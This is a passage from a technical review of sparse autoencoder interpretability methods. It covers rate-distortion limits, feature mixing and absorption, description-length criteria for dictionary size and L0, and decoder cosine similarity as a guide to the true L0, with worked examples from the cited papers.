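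### The price of a monosemantic dictionary

For one simple case, Mencattini and colleagues find an exact relation between rate and distortion. The features are at right angles, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. The SAE has no biases and at most one latent per feature. Each latent fires only when its feature is present, and then writes it at full strength. Under these assumptions,

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of features present}]$$

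An input with five features has a squared error of 5 if no latent fires, and each latent that fires reduces the error by 1. In data with two features present on average, a monosemantic SAE of this kind has an average error of 0.2 at an L0 of 1.8 and 1 at an L0 of 1. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, its average error cannot fall below the summed probabilities of the features that have no latent, however many latents fire.

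The ground-truth SAE from the fifty-feature data roughly fits this relation. Its L0 of 5 and error of 4.88 add up to 9.88, and the firing probabilities that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state add up to about 9.9. However, they state a true L0 of 11, which would imply an error of 6. The measured error could be lower because features vary in strength and BatchTopK drops the weakest latents first.

The relation no longer holds when the decoder has a bias, because the bias lowers the error without activating any latent. For example, a feature that is present on 40% of inputs and has no latent adds 0.4 to the error without a bias, but only 0.24 with the best bias.

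### Three features and two latents

A mixed dictionary can do better than the relation allows. The smallest example that Mencattini and colleagues work out has three features, $i$, $j$ and $k$, but only two latents. Both latents may fire on the same input ($K = 2$ in their notation), so the limit on active latents has no effect and the only constraint is width.

One dictionary has separate latents for $j$ and $k$ and none for $i$. The other has a latent for $k$ and a joint latent that writes $f_i + f_j$ when both $i$ and $j$ are present. The table lists the error of each dictionary on every combination of features. The probabilities are made up for illustration, and no feature is present on the remaining 51% of inputs.

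| Features present | Probability | Error, separate latents | Error, joint latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ only | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| $j$ only | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| $k$ only | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| $i$ and $j$ | 0.12 | 1 | 0 |
| $i$ and $k$ | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| $j$ and $k$ | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |

The dictionaries differ on four rows. The joint latent saves 1 when $i$ and $j$ are both present, with or without $k$, and costs 1 when $j$ is present without $i$. It therefore gives the lower error exactly when

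$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed features are present. In the table, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.10. The expected error is 0.19 with separate latents and 0.14 with the joint latent.

The mixed dictionary is also sparser. Its L0 is 0.41, compared with 0.51 for the separate latents, because it can activate one latent in place of two. It has both lower error and lower L0, so it scores better however error is weighed against sparsity.

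The relation for monosemantic dictionaries implies that matching the mixed dictionary's error of 0.14 takes an L0 of at least 0.56, because 0.70 features are present on average. It also takes a third latent. A second theorem generalizes this result. It assumes that no monosemantic SAE within the allowed L0 matches the best mixed one. That assumption immediately implies that a monosemantic SAE needs a higher L0 to do so, and the theorem adds how much higher.

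### Joint occurrence or correlation?

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that features mix because they occur together, not because they are correlated, and they call earlier correlation-based accounts "at best a proxy". The inequality does contain raw probabilities rather than a correlation. They mention a counterexample in which features mix at zero correlation and don't mix at strong correlation, but their appendix gives only the inequalities from which a reader could construct one.

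For $K = 2$, the left side of the inequality simplifies to the probability that $i$ and $j$ are both present, and the right side to the probability that $j$ is present without $i$. The joint latent therefore gives the lower error exactly when $i$ is present on more than half of the inputs that contain $j$. A sparse feature is present on less than half of all inputs, so if $i$ is sparse, this can happen only when $i$ and $j$ are positively correlated. So for sparse features, this case supports the correlation account more than it refutes it.

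When only one latent may fire, mixing can occur even if the features are uncorrelated. The condition for the joint latent then becomes $p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j$. Three independent features that are each present on 40% of inputs satisfy it, since the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.144. Independent features of equal frequency satisfy it only if each is present on more than about 38% of inputs, so sparse features do not.

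Even this example depends on setting the biases to zero. The table gives the expected error for the three features at 40%, first without a decoder bias and then with the best bias for each dictionary.

| | Separate latents for $j$ and $k$ | Joint latent for $i$ and $j$, plus one for $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.560 | 0.544 |
| Best bias | 0.366 | 0.401 |

With a bias, the separate latents have the lower error. This agrees with the covariance argument and the five-feature experiments of the previous section, although under TopK a smaller amount of mixing could still reduce the error.

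The other half of the claim, that strongly correlated features need not mix, depends on a different simplification. Mencattini and colleagues allow a latent to write either all of a feature or none of it. Suppose that $i$ is present on 10% of inputs, $j$ on 20%, and both on 8%, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Since $i$ is present on only 40% of the inputs that contain $j$, the inequality rules out the joint latent. But if the SAE has a bias and the latent for $j$ may write a fraction of $f_i$, the best reconstruction mixes 0.375 of $f_i$ into that latent, which reduces the error from missing $i$ from 0.090 to 0.068.

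In one of their experiments, an SAE with three latents, two of which may fire at once, is trained on four features that each fire with probability 0.2. It starts out nearly monosemantic and drifts toward a mixed dictionary. This is not clear evidence that mixing can occur without correlation, because the paper describes the features as four orthogonal directions in two dimensions, where at most two directions can be orthogonal. If the features really lay in two dimensions, their overlap could explain the drift.

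### When L0 and width are high enough

According to the paper, reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or distortion requires different training data. But a researcher may accept a higher rate. In the three-feature example, a third latent and an L0 of 0.70 are enough for the correct dictionary to have no error. Would reconstruction and sparsity then select that dictionary?

Reconstruction and sparsity together would not identify the right dictionary if one feature occurs only with another, because feature absorption then gives the same reconstruction error as the correct dictionary at a lower L0. If the correct dictionary has latents for $f_i$, $f_j$ and $f_k$, and feature $i$ never occurs without feature $j$, then a dictionary with latents for $f_j$, $f_i + f_j$ and $f_k$ also reconstructs every input exactly. It uses one fewer active latent than the correct dictionary whenever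 $i$ is present.

A wider dictionary can gain the same advantage when the features are not nested. Seven latents, one for each combination in the first table, rebuild every input exactly with at most one active latent. Their L0 is 0.49, versus 0.70 for the correct dictionary. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a similar conclusion for an idealized SAE that penalizes the sum of the latents' values. As the dictionary widens, the SAE divides the data more finely, until every set of activations that differ only in scale has its own latent.

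Dorrell also derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever its width, for an idealized SAE with a decoder bias and latent values that can be optimized for each input instead of computed by a one-layer encoder. The condition concerns the values that other latents take while a given latent is off. Two features meet it if each still covers its full range while the other is absent, regardless of the angle between their directions. For features $i$ and $j$ that are either present or absent, this means some inputs must contain only $i$, some only $j$, and some neither.

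Independent sparse features meet this requirement, and highly correlated ones can too, but a feature that occurs only with another does not. So when each feature has its own latent, whether a combination of features ever occurs can matter more than how often it does. But meeting the requirement doesn't prove that a dictionary is the best one.

Small experiments suggest that reconstruction and sparsity together can identify the right dictionary when features are not nested. Chanin and colleagues gave an SAE two latents for two features, using the same positive and negative correlations that had made a single latent mix them. The SAE learned both features exactly, even with a weak sparsity penalty.

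Larger experiments are less encouraging. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU SAEs across ten settings, using 256 features in 64 dimensions and either 256 or 512 latents. Reconstruction error was close to zero, but no SAE recovered the full dictionary. In the best setting, only 3.6% of features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and none of 3,300 further runs with a more common training method recovered the full dictionary.

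The error was probably low because far too many latents were active. Every setting averaged at least 75 active latents, whereas the data contained four to eight features per input. With more active latents than dimensions, almost any set of directions can rebuild an activation. Plascencia's results therefore show that low error is weak evidence of recovery when L0 is too high, but they don't cover the case where L0 is correct.

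The results also show that training does not necessarily find the dictionary that is optimal in theory. Plascencia cites a proof that, for two nested features and ideal latent values, the best dictionary has one latent along the general feature and one along the sum of the two. But none of the trained SAEs had a latent that met the study's definition of merging two features, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair.

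Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did match both dictionary size and sparsity to the true values. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions with 20 present on average, and their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct activations by itself. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

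When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so an SAE with 43% recovery and one with 7% would look about the same on the usual plot. TopK's advantage is surprising because, by the covariance argument, it should mix independent features more than BatchTopK does. If it did so here, the effect was too small to prevent recovery when all features were equally frequent.

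These failures could have occurred because training did not find the dictionary with the lowest error, or because the correct dictionary does not have the lowest error even at the correct settings. The second cause is plausible because the features overlap so much. By a rough estimate, an encoder that uses the true directions would give at least 40 absent features a larger value than a typical present feature, so it would often activate the wrong latents. Measuring the error of a ground-truth SAE on these data, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did on theirs, would help distinguish the two causes.

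## Can the shortest description pick the dictionary?

Description length puts L0, width and reconstruction error on one scale, the number of bits needed to transmit the activations. On simple synthetic data, the description is shortest at the true dictionary size. When features are correlated, minimizing description length can favor a wrong dictionary. On real activations, the choice of dictionary depends on how much error the researcher permits and how the bits are counted.

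### Codes that include the model

The minimum description length (MDL) principle favors the model that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the model itself. Under the best code, an event of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an event of probability 1/8 takes 3. A model that predicts the data well therefore gives short messages, but a complicated model takes many bits to send. A two-part code adds up the two costs. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), where the data are labels $y$ for inputs $x$, the length is

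$$L_{2p} = \min_\theta \big\{ L(\theta) - \log Q_\theta(y \mid x) \big\}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the parameters $\theta$, and the second is the number needed to send the data once the receiver has the parameters. Network parameters are real numbers, so the sender must round them, and the precision affects the balance between the two terms.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied the principle to small patches of photographs. They write a patch as $y = Da + e$, where $D$ is the dictionary, $a$ holds the few nonzero coefficients and $e$ is the error. Their message has three parts:

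$$L(y, a, D) = L(e \mid a, D) + L(a \mid D) + L(D)$$

Because the message contains the error, the receiver recovers the patch exactly, and nobody has to decide how much error is acceptable. The message also uses bits to specify which coefficients are nonzero, their signs and their sizes. The number of bits needed for the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of directions. With $n$ patches, each number in the dictionary takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, plus a smaller amount that depends on how smooth the direction is. An extra direction is worth including only if it saves more bits on the coefficients and the error than it adds to the dictionary.

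Ramírez and Sapiro search for the best size in two ways. A forward search adds one direction at a time until the total stops falling. A backward search starts with a large dictionary and removes the least used directions. The table gives their results for one photograph, which takes 8 bits per pixel uncompressed.

| Search | Directions | Bits per pixel | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 |
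| Forward | 34 | 5.19 | 800 |
| Forward, with shortened training | 20 | 5.22 | 150 |

The dictionary sizes differ by a factor of more than eight, but the description lengths differ by less than 2%. The backward search started from 250 directions and stopped at a large dictionary, while the forward searches started from none and stopped at small ones. Because the minimum is so flat, the starting point may affect the chosen dictionary size more than the criterion does.

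### A dip at the true size

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues suggest defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". They write the activations as a matrix product $A = SD$, where $S$ is the sparse code and $D$ the dictionary, and count the bits needed for both. A larger dictionary takes more bits, but it may allow a sparser code that takes fewer, so the total may be smallest at an intermediate dictionary size.

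Bricken and colleagues tested this on sparse vectors projected at random into 32 dimensions. They used a classical dictionary-learning algorithm, not an SAE, to learn dictionaries of many sizes at many strengths of the sparsity penalty. They estimated the information by sorting the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and adding up $-\log_2$ of each entry's frequency. When they plotted error against total information, the dictionaries with the true number of directions gave the best combinations of the two. The learned directions also matched the true ones best at that size. As the size passed the true number, the curve turned back, which they call a bounce.

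Bricken and colleagues write that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find. They also ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Their way of setting the top of the histogram is clearly provisional. They use the largest entry across all experiments, so one extra run with an unusually large entry would change the bit counts of all the others.

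### The MDL-SAE procedure

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn the idea into a procedure for choosing the width and L0 of an SAE. As in Mencattini and colleagues' account of rate and distortion, a sender transmits latent values from which a receiver rebuilds the activation, but Ayonrinde and colleagues count the cost in bits instead of active latents. The procedure has five steps:

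1. Fix a tolerance, the largest acceptable error. This can be a reconstruction error, or a limit on the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0s that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values, and add up the entropies.
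5. Keep the SAE with the smallest total.

If latent $i$ takes the rounded value $\alpha$ on a fraction $p^i_\alpha$ of the activations, the total is

$$H = -\sum_{i,\alpha} p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha$$

This is the average number of bits per activation under the best code for each latent. For example, a latent that is either on or off takes 0.469 bits if it is on for 10% of activations and 0.081 bits if it is on for 1%. The formula leaves out the decoder, which the sender transmits only once, so the bits it adds per activation shrink as the number of activations grows.

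The formula also treats the latents as if they had nothing to do with one another. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by a requirement they call independent additivity. If $e(z)$ is the explanation of a set of latent values, then

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

so that a person can understand each latent alone and combine the results. Without this property, a person would have to study combinations of latents, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs. The property also lets a researcher change one latent and predict the effect without keeping track of the others.

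An ordinary SAE is independently additive because each active latent adds its own vector to the output. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the effect of one latent would then depend on the rest. Independent additivity is therefore needed for interpretation rather than compression, since the shortest possible code would use every dependence between latents.

### A bound, and an example from GPT-2

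A simpler formula gives an upper bound when the firing frequencies are unknown. The sender lists the active latents. Naming one of $D$ latents takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and its value takes $B$ bits, so the whole list takes about

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, which has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per value, the description length is $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or about 1,405 bits per token. Width affects the length much less than L0 does, because the length depends only on the logarithm of width. If the SAE needed only 64 active latents, its dictionary could be 26% wider without increasing the description length.

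They compare this with two extremes. One sends the activation's 768 coordinates directly, which takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. (Unlike latent values, these coordinates have signs, so 8 bits each, or 6,144 in total, would be fairer.) The other is a one-hot code, whose dictionary has a separate latent for every possible activation, so L0 is 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE was trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so this dictionary has $50{,}257^{128}$ latents.

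The paper prints 13,993 bits for the one-hot code, but its formula gives $7 + 128 \log_2 50{,}257$, or about 2,006 bits. The printed number comes from multiplying by 7 instead of adding 7. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but the one-hot code comes second and the raw activations last.

This ranking depends on a loose bound. The order in which the sender lists the active latents carries no information, and a code that ignores it needs only about 1,102 bits for the SAE. The one-hot code can also be shortened. GPT-2's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, which is 64.5 tokens on average. Sending the position and those tokens takes about 1,014 bits, and the receiver can then look up the exact activation. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the one-hot code is shorter than the SAE's. Its real drawback is its impossibly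 large decoder, which the procedure does not count.

### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs directly on the images, not on a network's activations, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data. All the SAEs they compared had a test error of about 0.0150. Rounding the values to roughly 5 bits changed the error by 0.0001, about as much as the error varied between SAEs.

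| SAE | What the latents look like |
|---|---|
| Narrow, high L0 | Small fragments of digits or, at the extreme, dense patterns that cover much of the image |
| Shortest description | Longer strokes that several digits could share |
| Wide, low L0 | Nearly whole digits, similar to images in the data set |

In narrow SAEs, the values of the active latents take up most of the message. In wide ones, the total length rises again because it takes more bits to specify which latents are active. The minimum between them resembles the dip in Anthropic's synthetic data. Strokes are also a sensible way to break up digits, because an SAE can reuse them. However, MNIST has no known true dictionary, so this is a judgment by eye, and the experiment used only one tolerance.

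Leaving out the decoder may also have affected where the minimum falls. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. Ramírez and Sapiro's code uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for each number in the dictionary. At that rate, each latent would add about 0.10 bits per image, and 1,000 latents would add about 104. Counting these bits would favor a narrower dictionary.

### Features that occur together

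Choosing SAEs by error and L0 alone favors feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues show with a small example that description length sometimes prevents it. Features $A$ and $B$ are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each, and both fire when both features are present. The split dictionary has three latents, one for $A$ alone, one for $B$ alone and one for the two together. Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly. If $H(p)$ is the entropy of a latent that is on with probability $p$, their description lengths are

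$$H(p_A) + H(p_B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both features are present. The table works this out for $p_A = p_B = 0.1$. Its last column gives the length under a joint code, which sends a single message for the whole combination of latents.

| Features | Dictionary | L0 | Bits, latents coded separately | Bits, joint code |
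|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, $p_{AB} = 0.01$ | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Independent, $p_{AB} = 0.01$ | Three latents | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Correlated, $p_{AB} = 0.05$ | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| Correlated, $p_{AB} = 0.05$ | Three latents | 0.15 | 0.859 | 0.848 |

The split dictionary always has the lower L0. With separate codes, its description is longer when the features are independent and shorter when they are strongly correlated. The two dictionaries' descriptions are equally long when both features are present on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of only 0.16.

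The two dictionaries always have the same description length under a joint code, because both encode which of the same four combinations is present. The criterion can therefore distinguish them only if the latents are coded separately. The extra length of separate codes measures how strongly the latents depend on one another. Among dictionaries that rebuild the same data exactly from on-or-off latents, the one whose latents are closest to independent has the shortest description. This is the correct dictionary if the model's own features are independent, but it can be the wrong one if the model represents $A$ and $B$ as two correlated features.

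The three-feature example from the previous section shows the same problem. A dictionary with seven latents, one for each combination of features, had a lower L0 than the correct dictionary with three. When the latents are coded separately, the seven-latent dictionary also has the shorter description, at 2.26 bits compared with 2.34, because two of the features occur together much more often than they would by chance.

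These examples probably exaggerate the problem, because their features are either on or off. If two features vary in strength independently, a single latent for both cannot reproduce the two strengths. The split dictionary then has a higher error, which counts against it at a fixed tolerance.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) explains the opposing pressure with an imaginary vocabulary, as an intuition for its theorems on when a sparse dictionary recovers a model's features. Someone with very few words might define "sidewalktree" for two things they often see together. To describe a tree by itself, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. This vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and it would take two words instead of one to describe a tree alone. The argument requires a limited vocabulary, because the three-latent dictionary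 has room for "tree alone", "sidewalk alone" and "sidewalktree".

### Nested features and hierarchical codes

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a feature that occurs only when another does, as "bird" occurs only with "animal". An ordinary SAE can represent the pair with two latents that never fire together, one for birds and one for all other animals. This is feature absorption, because the "animal" latent does not fire on birds. The description length is $H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B)$, where $p_A$ is the probability of an animal and $p_B$ that of a bird.

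Their alternative is a hierarchical code. The sender first transmits whether "animal" is active, and transmits "bird" only if it is. The length is then

$$H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_{B \mid A})$$

where $p_{B \mid A}$ is the probability that an animal is a bird. For this code the paper gives an L0 of $p_A + p_{B \mid A}$, but by its own definitions the value should be $p_A + p_B$. The table compares the options for $p_A = 0.1$ and $p_B = 0.05$, and adds the case of an ordinary SAE whose "animal" latent also fires on birds.

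| Latents and code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
| "Other animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| "Animal" and "bird", hierarchical code | 0.15 | 0.569 |

With the ordinary code, the dictionary with absorption has a much shorter description. With the hierarchical code, the dictionary without absorption has the shorter description, but only by 0.004 bits. That advantage disappears if the absorbed pair also gets a joint code, which takes the same 0.569 bits. The hierarchical code also requires the sender and the receiver to know that birds are animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest designing SAEs whose latents form trees, in which a latent can fire only if its parent does. Such SAEs would still satisfy independent additivity, because a person could understand each tree separately.

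### The tolerance decides L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that MDL cannot choose an L0 for a given width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed width, error falls as L0 rises, so only one L0 gives any particular error. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formal definition also admits SAEs with less error than the tolerance, but the shortest description will normally belong to the lowest L0 that qualifies. In both cases, setting the tolerance also sets L0. MDL can only compare SAEs that differ in both width and L0, such as a wide dictionary with a low L0 and a narrow one with a high L0.

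If the tolerance is too loose, the procedure can select a mixed dictionary even when the width is right. In the data with fifty features, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, and all its latents were mixed. The correct dictionary would need about seven active latents to reach the same error, based on the relation between L0 and error in the previous section. Both dictionaries have fifty latents, so the mixed one has the shorter description because it uses fewer active latents. A tolerance close to zero would exclude it, but SAEs on language models always leave some error (the GPT-2 example leaves 7% of the variance unexplained), and nobody knows how strict the tolerance would have to be.

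In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance by measuring how much error in a model's activations its downstream tasks can tolerate. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely, then tested how well a fixed linear readout still performed three tasks. Performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions hardly fell until the rounded activations explained only about 80% of the variance. For depth estimation, they had to explain about 90% to keep 95% of the accuracy. This is a more principled way to choose a tolerance, but the tolerance depends on the task, so the choice of dictionary may too.

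### Charging for the error

The objection applies to the MDL-SAE procedure and not to description length in general. If the message also includes the error, as Ramírez and Sapiro's does, SAEs with different errors become comparable and a fixed width can have a best L0. Fel and colleagues use a code of this kind for a relative of the SAE in which directions come in blocks that switch on together. With $G$ blocks, $k$ of them active, the length per activation is

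$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The terms are the bits needed to name the active blocks and to encode their values $z$, the remaining error $r$, and the dictionary $D$, which is shared among $N$ activations. The researcher still chooses $\delta$, the error permitted in each direction. If the remaining error has variance $\lambda$ in some direction, reducing it to $\delta$ takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\lambda/\delta)$ bits, or none if $\lambda$ is already below $\delta$. For example, a variance of $16\delta$ takes 2 bits.

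Fel and colleagues trained 288 models on DINOv3, each with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 of them active, and 1 to 32 directions per block. A model with one direction per block is essentially an SAE. Reconstruction improved whenever any of these numbers rose, so they ranked the models by description length instead. In the design with the clearest minimum, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. On this evidence, single directions are not the best units for DINOv3, whatever the L0 and width. But the minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust only the direction of the effect. They used the comparison to choose block size, not L0 or width.

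A rough calculation, which is not from any of these papers, shows how such a code could be used to choose L0 in a language model. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports the errors used here, for TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Suppose the remaining error is spread evenly over the model's 2,304 dimensions and is above $\delta$ in all of them. Reducing the error from $E_1$ to $E_2$ then saves $1{,}152 \log_2(E_1/E_2)$ bits, whatever the value of $\delta$. The table compares the bits saved by doubling L0 from 20 to 40 with the bits needed to encode the twenty extra latents. The simple code is the bound $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$, and the tighter code does not encode the order of the latents.

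| Width | Bits saved on the error | Cost, simple code, 7-bit values | Cost, simple code, 5-bit values | Cost, tighter code, 7-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 363 | 380 | 340 | 282 |
| 16,384 | 390 | 420 | 380 | 322 |
| 65,536 | 425 | 460 | 420 | 362 |

With the simple code and 7-bit values, an L0 of 20 gives the shorter description at every width, but with 5-bit values or the tighter code, an L0 of 40 does. This assumes that 5-bit values leave the error unchanged. We can therefore use description length to choose L0 at a fixed width if it includes the bits needed to encode the error, but here the choice depends on details of the code that have nothing to do with the model's features. In a real SAE, the error is probably uneven across dimensions, which would change the number of bits saved.

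A complete MDL analysis would settle some of these details by using the most efficient code available, but that code would encode latents jointly, which violates the assumption that people read them separately. Once a researcher rules out joint codes for interpretability, compression no longer determines which of the remaining codes is right.

### Language models and the cost of the search

Nobody appears to have published a run of the full MDL-SAE procedure on a language model. We can use the same Gemma-2-2B errors to test roughly whether the description length has a minimum as width grows. The following lengths assume an error tolerance of 2.50, the simple code and 7-bit values.

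| Width | L0 needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 40 | 760 |
| 16,384 | about 24, by interpolation | about 495 |
| 65,536 | 20 or less | at most 460 |

The description gets shorter with each increase in width, and the order is the same under the tighter code. Including the decoder does not change this if its bits are spread over enough activations. At $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per number and 500 million activations, the widest decoder adds only about 4 bits per token. If there is a single minimum at this layer and tolerance, it lies above 16,384 latents and could lie far above 65,536. Three widths are too few to tell whether the description length falls and then rises again, as Anthropic hoped to find.

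The decoder adds more bits per token when the description covers fewer activations. For the GPT-2 SAE, it would add about half a bit per token over 500 million activations but about 190 bits over one million. In ordinary statistics the amount of data is given, but a researcher can generate as many activations from a language model as they like, so they also have to choose how many to count. The more activations they use, the fewer bits per token a wide dictionary adds, even though the model and its features stay the same.

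Testing more widths takes a lot of compute, because the procedure needs many trained SAEs that all meet the same tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, but do not test, adding the entropy to the training loss so that a single run could minimize description length directly.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a training objective for ordinary dictionary learning that includes similar costs:

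$$\sum_j \Big( \|x_j - D a_j\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_k |a_{kj}| \Big) + \sum_k \max_j |a_{kj}|$$

Here $x_j$ is one input, $D$ is the dictionary, and $a_{kj}$ is the coefficient of direction $k$ for that input. The first term penalizes the error and the second penalizes the coefficients. The third penalizes each direction by its largest absolute coefficient on any input. A direction adds nothing to this term only if no input uses it, so training can remove directions that add more to the third term than they save in the other two. The paper interprets the three terms as code lengths, but they are not actual numbers of bits, and the researcher still has to set $\lambda_1$, which determines how much the coefficients count relative to the error.

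## Can the true L0 be read from the decoder?

If a wrong L0 makes latents mix features, the dictionary itself may contain signs that L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which the latents' directions are least alike. This needs no labels, error tolerance or bit count. On synthetic data, the method finds the true L0 or comes very close. On language models, it can indicate that an L0 is much too low, but the evidence is weaker for any particular value, including the 200 to 250 they estimate for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

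### Why mixing makes latents more alike

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposite. When many latents take in part of the same frequent feature, they have a component in common, so their similarities move away from zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the decoder pairwise cosine similarity, $c_{\text{dec}}$. For $h$ latents with directions $w_i$, it is

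$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

where $\binom{h}{2} = h(h-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. The absolute value matters because one latent may contain a positive part of a feature and another a negative part. Their similarity is then negative and would otherwise cancel a positive one elsewhere.

The proof that mixing raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ is short. Take features $f_1, \dots, f_h$ and one more feature $g$, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. In the correct dictionary, $w_i = f_i$, so every pair has a similarity of zero and $c_{\text{dec}} = 0$. In the mixed dictionary, each latent also contains some amount $\gamma_i$ of $g$:

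$$w_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\; f_i + \gamma_i\, g$$

Three of the four terms in the dot product of $w_i$ and $w_j$ are zero because the features are at right angles, which leaves $\gamma_i \gamma_j$. The pair adds $|\gamma_i \gamma_j|$ to the sum. For example, with $\gamma_i = 0.3$ and $\gamma_j = -0.2$, it adds 0.06. If at least two latents contain some of $g$, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is above zero.

In this proof, $g$ has no latent of its own, as happens when a dictionary is too narrow. When only L0 is too low, $g$ usually does have a latent, and its similarity to latent $i$ is $|\gamma_i|$, which is larger than $|\gamma_i\gamma_j|$. Suppose that in the five-feature data the latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each have a cosine of 0.2 with $f_0$. The six pairs among these latents each have a similarity of 0.04, and their four pairs with the latent for $f_0$ each have a similarity of 0.2, so $c_{\text{dec}}$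 is 0.104. Without the latent for $f_0$, it would be 0.04. In a wide dictionary, this difference is negligible because a single latent belongs to very few of the pairs.

The measure also ranks the dictionaries correctly in the earlier three-feature example, where error, L0 and description length did not. The dictionary with seven latents, one for each combination of features, had a lower L0 and a shorter description than the correct dictionary with three. But the average similarity over all 21 pairs of its latents is 0.47, compared with zero for the correct dictionary. For example, $f_i + f_j$ and $f_i + f_k$ have a similarity of 0.5. Feature absorption also raises the measure, since $f_j$ and $f_i + f_j$ have a similarity of 0.71. These comparisons assume that the model's own features are at right angles. If a model gives "bird" and "animal" similar directions, the correct dictionary also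 contains two similar latents.

Latents can mix features without raising $c_{\text{dec}}$. For example, $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ each mix two features equally, but their similarity is zero because they are at right angles. The theorem covers a component that many latents share, so it does not imply that a dictionary with a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ is free of mixing.

### A sweep on synthetic data

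To use the measure, a researcher follows three steps:

1. Train SAEs that differ only in L0, over a wide range.
2. For each SAE, scale every decoder direction to length 1, compute the dot products of all pairs, and average their absolute values.
3. Choose the L0 with the lowest average. If the curve has no clear minimum, choose its elbow, which is the point just before the average jumps as L0 falls.

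Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first did this with BatchTopK SAEs on the data set of fifty features, using L0s from 2 to 25 and five training runs at each. The curve reached its minimum at 11, which they give as the true L0. If the true L0 is about 9.9, as their stated firing probabilities imply, the minimum is about one too high. They found roughly the same pattern with fifty features in 40 dimensions, where the directions had to overlap. Random directions in 40 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.13. If the features there are random, even the correct dictionary has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ near that value instead of zero.

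JumpReLU SAEs gave a second sign of the correct L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the weight of the sparsity penalty, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of weights. They report this plateau only for synthetic data, but looking for it does not require computing any similarities.

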